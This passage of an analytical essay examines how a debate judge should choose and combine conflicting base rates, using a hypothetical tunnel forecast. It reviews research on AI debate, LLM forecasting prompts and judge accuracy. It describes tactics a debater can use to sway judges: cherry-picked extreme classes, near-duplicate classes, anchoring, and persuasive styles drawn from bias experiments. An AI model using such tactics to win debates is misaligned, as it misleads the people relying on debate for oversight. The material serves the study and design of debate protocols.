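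No's new forecast of 46% for the new tunnel is odd because no reference class in the records has that rate. It rose from 15% mostly because he had underestimated the contractor's stations and bridges. His forecast for other contractors' tunnels has become less accurate, rising from 15% to 25% when the true share is 14%. The guarantee covers only his average accuracy over all the projects, so his forecasts for some kinds of project can get worse.

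### The guarantee and how much data it needs

The guarantee is that each forecaster ends up with a Brier score at least as good as before, and that the two then differ by more than the chosen amount on less than the chosen share of cases. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, give an explicit limit on the number of rounds:

rounds ≤ 16 × (*B*₁ + *B*₂) / (*α* × *ε*²)

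*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the initial Brier scores, *ε* is the difference that matters, and *α* is the share of cases to ignore. In the tunnel example, the limit is about 33,000 rounds, but two rounds were enough.

Behzad and colleagues were also the first to test the procedure on real data. They used five well-known datasets, including records on criminal reoffending, income and credit, and built pairs of models that were about equally accurate but disagreed about individuals. The procedure converged quickly, and the models ended up almost identical in all their predictions.

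They then reconciled collections of models, two at a time. If one model was accurate about a minority group and the others weren't, the others became more accurate about it too. Averaging the models doesn't necessarily preserve that accuracy. But the group has to be large enough for the procedure to detect, and three tunnels out of 400 are too few.

The tunnel example treats the 400 projects as the full population. If they are only a sample, some of the corrections will fit chance differences, and the forecasters may still disagree about future projects. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* estimates how much data would prevent this. Two forecasters who start with Brier scores of 0.1 or better would need up to 34,000 cases to be 95% sure of agreeing within 5 points on 95% of new cases. With the tunnel forecasters' scores and a looser target of 10 points on 90% of cases, the same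 formula gives about 4,300. The formula leaves out constant factors, so both numbers are rough, but 400 projects are clearly too few.

The requirement doesn't grow with the amount of detail recorded about each case or with the complexity of the forecasters. This is encouraging for AI debate, because debaters may be very complex systems. Someone who stores the forecasts and outcomes from thousands of debates could use them to correct both debaters before the next debate.

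Roth and colleagues stress that their result guarantees agreement but not truth. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Every day might have a 50% chance of rain, or God might have chosen the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's chance is either 0% or 100%. Records of rain alone can't distinguish these two possibilities. If two forecasters both say 50% every day, they agree, and the procedure won't correct them until someone produces better forecasts.

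The order of the corrections can also matter. In the first round of the tunnel example, No's average was wrong by 9.9 points and Yes's by 9.7. If the judge had corrected Yes first and then followed the usual rule, the debaters would have ended with forecasts of 50% and 46% for the new tunnel. They would have agreed by the 10-point standard, without any new evidence about this contractor's tunnels. When two forecasters converge on a number, a judge should therefore ask how many cases like the one she is judging went into it.

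### When the case falls in the remainder

Roth and colleagues consider what to tell Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom two models still disagree, when an important decision depends on a forecast about him. They admit that they can say nothing about his true probability, but they can promise that few people are in his position. This makes it practical for an institution to treat those people differently. It could send their cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever forecast is better for them.

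The organiser of many debates could do something similar and save human experts for the questions on which forecasters still disagree after trying to reconcile their forecasts. For a question about a tunnel, a panel of engineers might help, but giving the tunnel the benefit of the doubt makes no sense because it has no interests. But people are likely to hold debates about exactly the questions on which good forecasters disagree, so these questions could make up most of a debate judge's work even if they are a small part of an insurer's.

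The contractor's record of 1 in 3 doesn't rule out either debater's rate, because chance could easily produce that record whether the true rate is 60% or 15%. More relevant cases would let the judge choose between the two reference classes for the new tunnel.

Suppose instead that the contractor had built 300 rail tunnels and opened 100 of them on time. We would expect 180 on-time openings at a 60% rate and 45 at a 15% rate. Chance alone would practically never produce so large a gap in either case, so the record would refute both rates, and each debater would have to move to about 33%. Even 18 tunnels would be enough to cast doubt on both rates. If 6 of them had opened on time, a result this far from either debater's expectation would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if his rate were correct.

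### Rare and unprecedented events

A judge needs a much longer record when the event is rare. Suppose one debater's class gives a disaster a 1% chance, the other's gives it 5%, and none of the past cases belonging to both classes ended in disaster. A clean record would become surprising (less than a 5% chance) at 59 such cases if the true rate were 5%, and at 299 if it were 1%. With only 20 cases, a clean record would be expected at a rate of 1% and would still happen more than a third of the time at 5%.

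When an event is unprecedented, no past case belongs to both reference classes. If this contractor had never built a tunnel, even long records of its other projects and of other contractors' tunnels would not show what happens when it builds one. The debaters would have to argue about causes, and the judge should treat their percentages as starting points for that argument.

The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over advanced AI was harder still, because nobody has a list of events with agreed outcomes that both of their reference classes can be used to forecast. Without one, AIC has no common data to score, and the reconciliation procedure has no group of past cases that could show either of them is wrong.

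Hanson's suggestion of comparing track records is about the best substitute. Each side can apply its method to questions with known outcomes that both methods can answer, such as how fast earlier technologies spread. If one method has usually done better, the judge has a reason to prefer it, provided nobody picked the questions to suit one side. She still has to decide whether the new question is similar enough to those for the record to count, and the debaters can disagree about that too.

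## Combining base rates from several reference classes

When neither reference class is clearly more appropriate, the judge can use both. Franklin thought any combination of two conflicting rates was unreliable, but forecasters who compete on accuracy often recommend consulting several classes.

### Training people to use comparison classes

Much of the evidence that base rates help human forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test by a certain date. The project randomly assigned them to a training course of up to an hour or to no training. The course taught them to look for comparison classes (another name for reference classes), but it also covered averaging, updating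 on new evidence and common biases.

The trained forecasters had better (lower) Brier scores than the untrained forecasters in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. In the second year, the trained forecasters averaged 0.34 and the untrained forecasters averaged 0.39, on an older version of the score that runs from 0 to 2.

In the last year of the Good Judgment Project, trained forecasters could tick which of ten principles from the course they had used. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that comparison classes were the only principle significantly associated with better forecasts. But the forecasters chose when to use them, so the association may partly reflect who used them and when. Another reason for caution is that, in the first year, a course without lessons on comparison classes improved scores by 11%, about as much as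 the course that included them. The course without them taught people to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases.

The trial therefore shows that a short course helps, but not how much of the gain came from base rates. It also didn't test whether using several classes is better than using one, and nobody was choosing classes to mislead the forecasters.

### Consulting several outside views

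In *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim argues for using several reference classes. He is a superforecaster, the Good Judgment Project's term for the most accurate 2% of its participants. He argues that a reference class always comes from some model of how the world works, so people with different models will find different classes.

One of Manheim's examples is how long Kim Jong Un will live. A demographer might start from North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68. Someone who thinks family matters would look at his father, who lived to 70, his grandfather, who lived to 82, and his brother, who died at 46. A political scientist might prefer dictators of small nuclear powers who saw what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, but Kim is the only member of that class. Manheim advises consulting several of these models.

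Manheim's readers asked how to weight the models. One pointed out that some deserve little weight because they are fragile or nearly duplicate a model already on the list. Manheim agreed that a simple average of models tends to beat a single model, but thought it was even better to work out what you can learn from each one.

He illustrates this with Tesla's share price, which stood at $1,800 after spending 90% of the previous year between $200 and $1,000. No average of past prices would be a good forecast. A forecaster who treats the price as moving at random from its current level can use past cases to estimate how far such shares usually move in six months. In the tunnel debate, the contractor's record may be evidence about its management, while the tunnel record may be evidence about the difficulty of digging. A judge who averages 60% and 15% ignores that difference.

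### Weighting past cases by similarity

A forecaster can weight each past case by how closely it resembles the new one, instead of weighting whole classes. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested two methods of forecasting from past cases in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. In a study of private-equity investments, forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few familiar analogies. In a study of film revenues, weighting past films by similarity produced better forecasts than regression models did.

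Executives often use very few comparison cases. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports that the head of a large film studio usually compared a new film with one earlier film, and had never used more than two. The same article describes a private-equity team that expected a return of about 50% on an investment, then found that this was more than double the return on the most similar investments. The article doesn't give the investment's eventual return, so we can't tell whether the team's estimate (the inside view) or the return on similar investments (the outside view) was closer.

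A simple version of similarity weighting divides the total weight of the projects that opened on time by the total weight of all projects. If the judge gives each of the contractor's three rail tunnels a weight of 1 and the 343 projects that share neither feature a weight of 0, the forecast depends on how she weights the projects that share one feature.

| Weight of each tunnel by another contractor (5 of 37 on time) | Weight of each other project by this contractor (11 of 17 on time) | Forecast |
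|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 46% |

The debaters now disagree about weights, but it is easier to see what Yes has to defend. If the contractor's stations and bridges have a weight of 0.5, the forecast reaches 50% only if another contractor's tunnel counts for about a ninth as much.

Someone also has to decide which features make projects similar. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"*, a practitioner's blog post from May 2026, describes a test that grouped US public transport projects by track length, number of stations, share of track underground and rolling stock, instead of by labels such as "metro" or "light rail". The new groups implied different allowances for cost overruns and delays. The author left costs and schedules out of the grouping so that outcomes could not influence which projects counted as similar. A debate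 judge could ask for the same precaution.

### Four calculations for the tunnel

The judge can also combine the rates directly. Four common methods rest on different assumptions but give fairly similar answers for the tunnel. The last column applies if the debaters argued for specific probabilities, one for 60% and the other for 15%.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
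| Plain average | (15% + 60%) / 2 | 37.5% | Tie |
| Log-odds average | Average the log-odds of 15% and 60%, then convert back | 34% | No's 15% |
| Independent adjustments | Start at 30% and adjust the odds once for each feature | 38% | Yes's 60% |
| Shrinkage | (1 + 10 × 0.30) / (3 + 10) | 31% | No's 15% |

All four results are below one half, so No wins a plain Yes-or-No debate. In a contest between forecasts of 60% and 15%, the winner depends on the method. The plain average produces a tie because it is always halfway between the two forecasts.

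A plain average of the two rates is right if the judge thinks one of them applies to the tunnel and has no idea which. Whatever happens, the Brier score for a forecast of 37.5% is 0.051 lower, and so better, than the average of the scores for 15% and 60%. If the tunnel opens late, for example, those two scores average 0.191, while 37.5% scores 0.141. In either case, though, 37.5% scores worse than the better of the two forecasts.

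An average also can't be higher than the highest rate that went into it or lower than the lowest. In the earlier example, the rates were 20% for all public projects, 40% for rail tunnels and 40% for this contractor. The plain average of the tunnel and contractor rates is 40%, even if the two features are separate advantages.

**Log-odds average.** The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is −1.73 for 15% and 0.41 for 60%. The average of these two values is −0.66, which converts back to 34%. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as big a step as going from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. Averaging log-odds therefore makes sense if a very low or very high rate reflects strong evidence, but not if the rate is extreme only because the class is small. If a class has three projects and all three opened on time, its log-odds are infinite,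 so including it makes the average 100% whatever the other rates are.

**Independent adjustments.** The odds of opening on time are 120 to 280 (0.43) for all public projects, 6 to 34 (0.18) for rail tunnels and 12 to 8 (1.5) for this contractor's projects. Being a tunnel therefore multiplies the general odds by 0.41, and having this contractor multiplies them by 3.5. Applying both adjustments gives odds of 0.43 × 0.41 × 3.5 = 0.62, or a probability of 38%. Thorn's pairing formula gave 21% because it combines the tunnel and contractor rates but ignores the general rate. In the example with rates of 20%, 40% and 40%, independent adjustments give 64%.

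This method assumes that the two features are unrelated among projects that opened on time, and also among projects that opened late. If so, we would expect the records to contain 0.6 on-time tunnels by this contractor (6 × 12 / 120) and 0.97 late ones (34 × 8 / 280). They contain one and two, which is consistent with the assumption, but three tunnels are too few to test it well. The method would be wrong if this contractor is punctual only because its projects rarely involve digging.

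**Shrinkage.** The contractor's record of 1 in 3 comes from the most similar projects but is too small to trust. Shrinkage pulls it towards the rate of a wider class by adding imaginary cases at that rate. Adding ten cases at 30% gives the judge 4 successes in 13, or 31%. She chooses how many cases to add by judging how much small groups of projects tend to differ from projects in general, and should add fewer if they differ a lot. Here the number hardly matters, because the answer is always between 30% and 33%.

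The choice of wider class matters much more. If she shrinks 1 in 3 towards the tunnels' rate of 15%, she gets 19%, but shrinking it towards the contractor's 60% gives 54%, and Yes wins. So a debater who has agreed to shrinkage can restart the original argument by disputing which wider class to use. Using all public projects avoids favouring either side's class, but it also ignores most of the information in those classes.

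### How a debater can move the result

A debater who knows that the judge will average the rates has a reason to look for an extreme one. Suppose the contractor began five of its projects in spring, all five opened on time, and work on the new tunnel will also begin in spring. If Yes cites this class instead of the contractor's whole record, the plain average rises from 37.5% to 57.5%. The log-odds average and the independent adjustments both go to 100%.

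A debater can also shift the average by citing near-duplicate classes. Yes might cite the contractor's whole record, its projects since 2005, its projects above a certain budget and its projects in one region. Suppose all four classes have rates of about 60%. They contain mostly the same projects, so together they give the judge little more information than the whole record alone. But averaging the four 60% rates with the tunnel record's 15% gives 51%, which favours Yes. No can do the same by citing four versions of the tunnel record against one of the contractor's, which brings the average down to 24%.

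Independent adjustments are far more vulnerable to near-duplicates, because each near-duplicate multiplies the odds by another 3.5. A single duplicate of the contractor's record raises the result from 38% to 68%, and three raise it to 96%. Kokotajlo explains that the Good Judgment Project also went beyond a simple average for its official forecasts, combining its volunteers' forecasts and then extremising the result (moving it away from 50%). That can help if the volunteers each know something different, but near-duplicate classes add almost no new information.

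### Testing four remedies

The table shows how four remedies perform against both tactics. The first row is the plain average without any protection. In the last column, Yes cites the five spring projects along with the contractor's record. Under the rule of one class per side, he cites only the spring projects.

| Rule | Neither tactic | Four near-identical classes | Five spring projects |
|---|---|---|---|
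| Average every class offered | 37.5% | 51% | 58% |
| One class per side | 37.5% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Median of the classes offered | 37.5% | 60% | 60% |
| Weights set in advance by number of projects | 30% | 45% | 35% |
| Group overlapping classes, then average the groups | 37.5% | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| The same, but shrink each rate towards 30% first | 34% | 34% | 35% |

Limiting each side to one reference class prevents duplicates but makes the choice of class more important. Each percentage-point change in a debater's rate moves the average by half a point, so a debater who cites the most extreme rate available has an advantage over one who cites a modest, well-supported rate.

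The median is the middle value, and people often use it because a single extreme value can't move it far. With two classes, it is the same as the average. With three, Yes can get the median he wants by adding one duplicate, since the median of 15%, 60% and 60% is 60%. The median works better if someone other than the debaters sets the list of classes. For the four classes in the original table (30%, 15%, 60% and 33%), the median is 32%. Replacing the 60% with 100% leaves the median at 32% but raises the average from 35% to 45%.

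Setting weights before anyone reveals the rates stops the judge from favouring a class because of its rate. Weighting by number of projects reduces the influence of the five spring projects, but it also gives wide classes more weight. If someone adds all 400 public projects to the list, they supply 400 of the 460 cases, and the tunnel's own features hardly affect the combined rate. Even if the judge doesn't know the rates when she sets the weights, the debaters may know them when they choose their classes.

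The judge can also work backwards from the verdict. For a plain weighted average to reach one half, the contractor's record needs a weight of at least 7/9, which is 3.5 times the weight of the record for rail tunnels. She may find it easier to judge whether the contractor matters at least 3.5 times as much as the type of project than to choose an exact weight.

The judge can handle duplicates by grouping classes that share most of their projects, averaging the rates within each group and then averaging across groups. The four versions of the contractor's record become one group with a rate of 60%. To apply the rule consistently, she could check what share of the smaller class is also in the larger one. All five spring projects are in the contractor's record, but only 3 of the contractor's 20 projects are rail tunnels. Those three rail tunnels, taken as a class, fall entirely within both groups,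 so the rule doesn't determine which group they belong in, and she would have to consider them separately.

Grouping still lets the spring projects raise the result by 10 points. Shrinking every rate towards 30% first, as if each class had ten more cases at that rate, removes most of that effect. The five spring projects fall from 100% to 53%, the contractor's 20 projects fall from 60% to 50%, and the 40 rail tunnels rise only from 15% to 18%. Extreme rates often come from small classes, which shrinkage affects most.

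Even with both remedies, a debater can raise the average by searching through a hundred irrelevant features to find a class of ten projects with seven on time. The shrunken rate for that class is 50%. If the class overlaps little with the others, it forms its own group and raises the average from 34% to 39%. Two such classes raise it to 42%. The judge should therefore apply Franklin's test of relevance before she includes a class in the average.

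Similarity weighting also protects against double counting, because each past project counts once however many classes contain it. Yes can cite the contractor's record four times without changing the forecast. He can still argue for similarity weights that favour his side, so the judge should settle them before she sees which projects opened on time.

### Asking AI models for several base rates

The simplest way to get an AI model to use base rates is to ask it to in the prompt. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts, including a plain control, on four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered the same 100 yes-or-no questions about events decided after its training data ended. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227 across the models.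 The table shows how some prompts changed the score compared with the control. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how often the event would occur in similar cases | −0.014 | No |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 | No |
| Consider multiple reference classes | −0.004 | No |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 | No |
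| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | Yes |

These results come from the study's main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models. In a simpler planned analysis, the prompt to start from the base rate did produce a significant improvement of 0.016, but the prompt about multiple classes still didn't. The study was too small to show that one class is better than several. The estimate for multiple classes is uncertain by about 0.01 in either direction, so the true gain could be as large as the one for starting from a base rate.

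The harm from the Bayesian reasoning prompt is clearer. Models given this prompt moved their forecasts an average of 19.9 points away from 50%, the most of any prompt, compared with 13.4 for the control. This may be because they treated overlapping evidence as independent, as the judge does when she adjusts for the contractor's record twice, but the experiment didn't test this.

Schoenegger and colleagues then combined the prompts that had looked most promising and added two models trained to reason at length, o1 and o1-mini. None of the combinations significantly improved on the control. Asking for both a base rate and step-by-step reasoning did not change the score in the main analysis.

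The evidence applies only indirectly to AI debate. One model produced the whole exchange in the simulated debate, so there was no opponent with its own aim. Nobody gave the models a set of records like the 400 projects either, though newer systems can look for such records themselves.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that could search for evidence before answering. The agent forecast each of 400 questions five separate times. A plain average of the five forecasts was more accurate than a single forecast, and averaging their log-odds helped slightly more. Murphy also tried shrinking the average towards 50%, but the best amount of shrinkage, when tuned on the data, was zero.

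These attempts differed because the agent searched for different evidence each time, and it was not trying to win. Its five attempts are therefore more like forecasts from five honest forecasters than like reference classes proposed by opposing debaters. The failure of shrinkage in this test is also weak evidence against shrinking a record of 1 in 3, since Murphy pulled forecasts towards 50% rather than towards the rate of a wider class.

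In the same work, giving the agent the historical rate for each type of data question had a negligible effect on its accuracy, apparently because it found better evidence by searching. A version of the agent that updated its probabilities by an explicit Bayesian calculation, using likelihoods estimated by the model, was less accurate than one that revised its forecast without a set formula. This is the second experiment in which explicit Bayesian reasoning made AI forecasts worse, although its procedure differed from the prompt used by Schoenegger and colleagues.

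### Instructions that assume a single class

Developers still tell some forecasting agents to start with one reference class. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on past prediction-market questions, with access to news articles published up to each forecast date. Their instructions tell the agent to find the base rate for "the relevant reference class" and anchor its first estimate there, and include a formula for turning a count of past events into a probability. The outside-view step doesn't explain what to do if two classes seem relevant and their rates differ.

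Access to research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models, but Ye and colleagues didn't compare starting from one reference class with starting from several. In October, *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) described a model of the same name that learned to forecast in the same environment. Its training rewarded accurate probabilities, so the model could in principle learn which kinds of class predict well without being told. Its scores improved through both better research and better use of the evidence, but the tests didn't examine its choice of reference classes.

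An agent working alone on the tunnel question might start from either 15% or 60%. If two agents with the same instructions debated opposite sides, one could start from the record of rail tunnels and the other from the contractor's record, and both would have followed their instructions.

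## How well human and AI judges weigh competing arguments

If two agents with the same instructions can start from 15% and 60%, a good verdict depends on the judge. No published experiment has tested AI debates over rival reference classes. The closest evidence comes from debates about detective stories, disputed medical claims, unfamiliar technologies, computer code and logic puzzles. One study used real forecasts, but its AI forecasters didn't argue opposite sides and no judge chose between them.

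### Which base rate seems relevant

In *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel argued that people rank competing pieces of information by how relevant they seem to the case and let the most relevant one dominate. Information seems more relevant when it is more specific, either because it describes a smaller group that the case belongs to or because people see it as pointing to a cause. People tend to combine two pieces of information only if both seem equally relevant.

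On this account, a judge in the tunnel debate would drop the 30% rate for all public projects as soon as she heard a rate for a narrower class, as Reichenbach's rule also requires. She might then rely mostly on the contractor's 1 in 3 because it is the most specific figure, even though it is based on only three projects.

Neither the tunnel class (15%) nor the contractor class (60%) is narrower than the other, so the judge might favor whichever has the better causal story. If the debater arguing Yes explains how well this contractor plans its purchases, and the debater arguing No only recites the tunnel count, the judge may ignore the 15%. But Bar-Hillel's participants solved written problems and didn't hear anyone argue for one statistic over another. In a debate, the No side might be able to get the judge to consider both rates by explaining why tunnels run late.

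### Style, order and anchoring

How a debater presents an argument can also sway a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story but could choose which to emphasise and how to interpret them, much as debaters can choose among accurate base rates.

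Liu and colleagues started with one plain debate for each story. They then had an AI model rewrite one side's arguments in one of four styles: anchoring, logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length. They did this for the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others. Each of 369 people read one debate, named the culprit and received a small bonus if they were correct.

The rewritten style shifted people's choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). People chose a side about 17 points more often when it used the style than when its opponent did, and the 8.6-point figure is half that difference.

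The estimates for the four styles ran from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and moved none of them away. The same styles might have less effect without this screening, although training a debater to win before AI judges would involve a similar selection.

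Anchoring, in which an early piece of information pulls later judgements towards it, bears most closely on base rates. A debater who opens with 60% may hope that the judge will adjust downwards from there instead of upwards from 15%. The estimated effect of anchoring was 9.2 points, but the interval runs from −2.4 to 20.4, so the true effect could be zero or twice the estimate. The anchors in this experiment were also facts about the crime that the judge had already seen, not numbers, and the anchoring style changed where a debater placed them.

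The order of speaking seemed to matter more. Participants named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, so the two percentages come from different pairs of stories. The culprit may have been easier to identify in the first pair.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that their AI judge was instead biased towards the second speaker. Their format let the second debater read and answer the first debater's statement within the same round. We can't tell from either experiment whether Yes would gain by citing 60% before No cites 15%.

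About 30% of the people who read a rewritten debate identified the side that had used the style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the style may have protected them, but they identified the side after naming the culprit, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

People who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. In a dispute over reference classes, both sides have counts, which are the closest thing to physical evidence.

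### Human judges who start with an opinion

A judge may come to the tunnel debate already believing that a good contractor can build anything on time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges with strong opinions about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o debated whether a claim was true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones.

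Participants also judged claims after hearing from a single AI adviser, which defended the true answer half the time and the false one otherwise. Researchers call this set-up consultancy. In both set-ups, the AI models could cite scientific sources and the judges could question them. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after the exchange, based on 448 sessions of each set-up.

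| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. For sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between debate and a single adviser was not statistically significant.

Hearing only one side is risky. Among judges who started with the right answer, only 49% kept it after a single adviser argued for the wrong one. A judge who hears only that this contractor finishes 60% of its projects on time is in a similar position. An opponent who cites the 15% at least tells her that another reference class exists.

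Rahman and colleagues also asked judges how confident they were and scored the answers with the Brier score, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.335 after hearing a single adviser and 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Someone who was right as often as the judges were after debate, but always reported 70% confidence, would have scored 0.21. In forecasting, a judge who has to give a probability can therefore pick the right side more often after a debate and still estimate the event's likelihood poorly.

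In a later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge questions about less familiar technologies. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten subjects such as supersonic airliners. Each participant chose a statement from a pair, read an exchange by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The study had 507 participants across several set-ups.

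People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they heard a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after they heard a single adviser. Only the gain from debate was statistically significant. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. With about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, the final gap of nine points could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate improved people's answers than that it worked better than a single adviser.

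Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same subject. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate, but the difference could be due to chance. If people carry lessons over like this, a judge who learns in one debate that tunnel projects often run late might remember it in the next.

In both experiments, one debater had to defend a statement that published evidence contradicted. But in the tunnel example, both debaters can cite accurate records and draw reasonable conclusions from them. Judges who are good at spotting a false claim about masks may be no better than chance at choosing between two true base rates.

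### AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debate to AI judges. The table shows the results for models given no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

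Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Every model in the table except Gemma was more accurate than the human judges both before and after the debate. The models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so for most of them the debate could add little useful information, and a persuasive case for the wrong answer could make them less accurate.

In another test, AI judges received instructions to hold a true or a false general belief about the subject. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. An AI judge instructed to believe that the contractor matters most might likewise favor the 60% more strongly after hearing both sides. But the judges in the test were also instructed to answer from the assigned point of view,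 so some of them may just have been following those instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did change its mind in some cases, and its accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

Rahman and colleagues reported better results for AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debate, and 78.5% when it adopted a human participant's background and beliefs and the debaters knew this. Every type of AI judge did better with debate than with a single adviser. The debaters in that study could quote scientific sources, whereas those in Carro and colleagues' experiment relied on what they already knew, which the judges often knew too.

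Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more closely at when debate helps a weak AI judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model answered a programming problem or logic puzzle and defended its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether the answer was right and argued for its own view. A weaker model then judged the answer. For comparison, the judge also heard the defence without a critic.

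The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 here and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
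| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The first three gains were statistically significant, although the one on code shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that were reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from those of the models' general ability.

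Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe one case in which a critic helped the judge and another in which the judge rejected a correct criticism. In the first, a program had to decide whether it could build a tree-shaped network with a given total size. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for three nodes was 5, but the program would accept 3. The judge worked through this example and rejected the program, which it had accepted when there was no critic. In the second case, a critic correctly said that another program gave the wrong answer when the input was 0. The judge accepted the program anyway, wrongly claiming that it handled 0 as a special case.

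Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals in the three successful pairs, the scores stayed about the same and the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

A judge in the tunnel debate can't expect the same help from a critic. One wrong output shows that a program is faulty, but one late project doesn't show that the contractor's record is the wrong reference class. If No objects that 17 of the contractor's 20 projects were not tunnels, the judge can confirm this in a minute and still not know how much it matters. Marcellino's fact-checking experiment also found that judges can trust a debater too much after confirming an irrelevant statement.

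The critics in this experiment chose their own side, so the judge could learn something from which side a critic took. If the rules assign a debater to argue No, the judge learns nothing from his taking that side. He would also have to give reasons, which may take more than one message. In the tunnel debate, the No debater introduces the 15% in his first reply, but the contractor's record of 1 in 3 comes up only later.

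### Why the results differ

Debate seems to help most when it gives judges information they lack and can use. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the human judges knew little about the technologies, so the debaters could teach them something, while most of the AI judges already knew the answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that the gap between debater and judge may also need to be moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to gain much from them, while the small open models may have been too weak to evaluate their arguments. This explanation is tentative because the researchers didn't vary the gap directly, and the human judges gained even though their gap was presumably the largest.

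Liu and colleagues compared one way of arguing with another, not people's answers before and after a debate, so their results don't contradict the gains that human judges made in the other experiments. A person can learn from a debate and still lean towards the side with the more persuasive style. The effect of 8.6 points is similar in size to the 4 to 6 points by which slanted advisers moved investors in Barron and Fries's experiment.

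The judge in the tunnel debate probably knows as little about her question as the people in these studies did about theirs, so she can learn a lot from both debaters. Once she knows all four base rates, though, the debaters still disagree about how much each one matters. None of these experiments measured whether judges can resolve that kind of disagreement.

### Forecasters who read each other's reasons

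Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested AI models on real forecasting questions, but the models were cooperating. The study used 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and all the outcomes were known by the time of the analysis. Three models forecast each question separately, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

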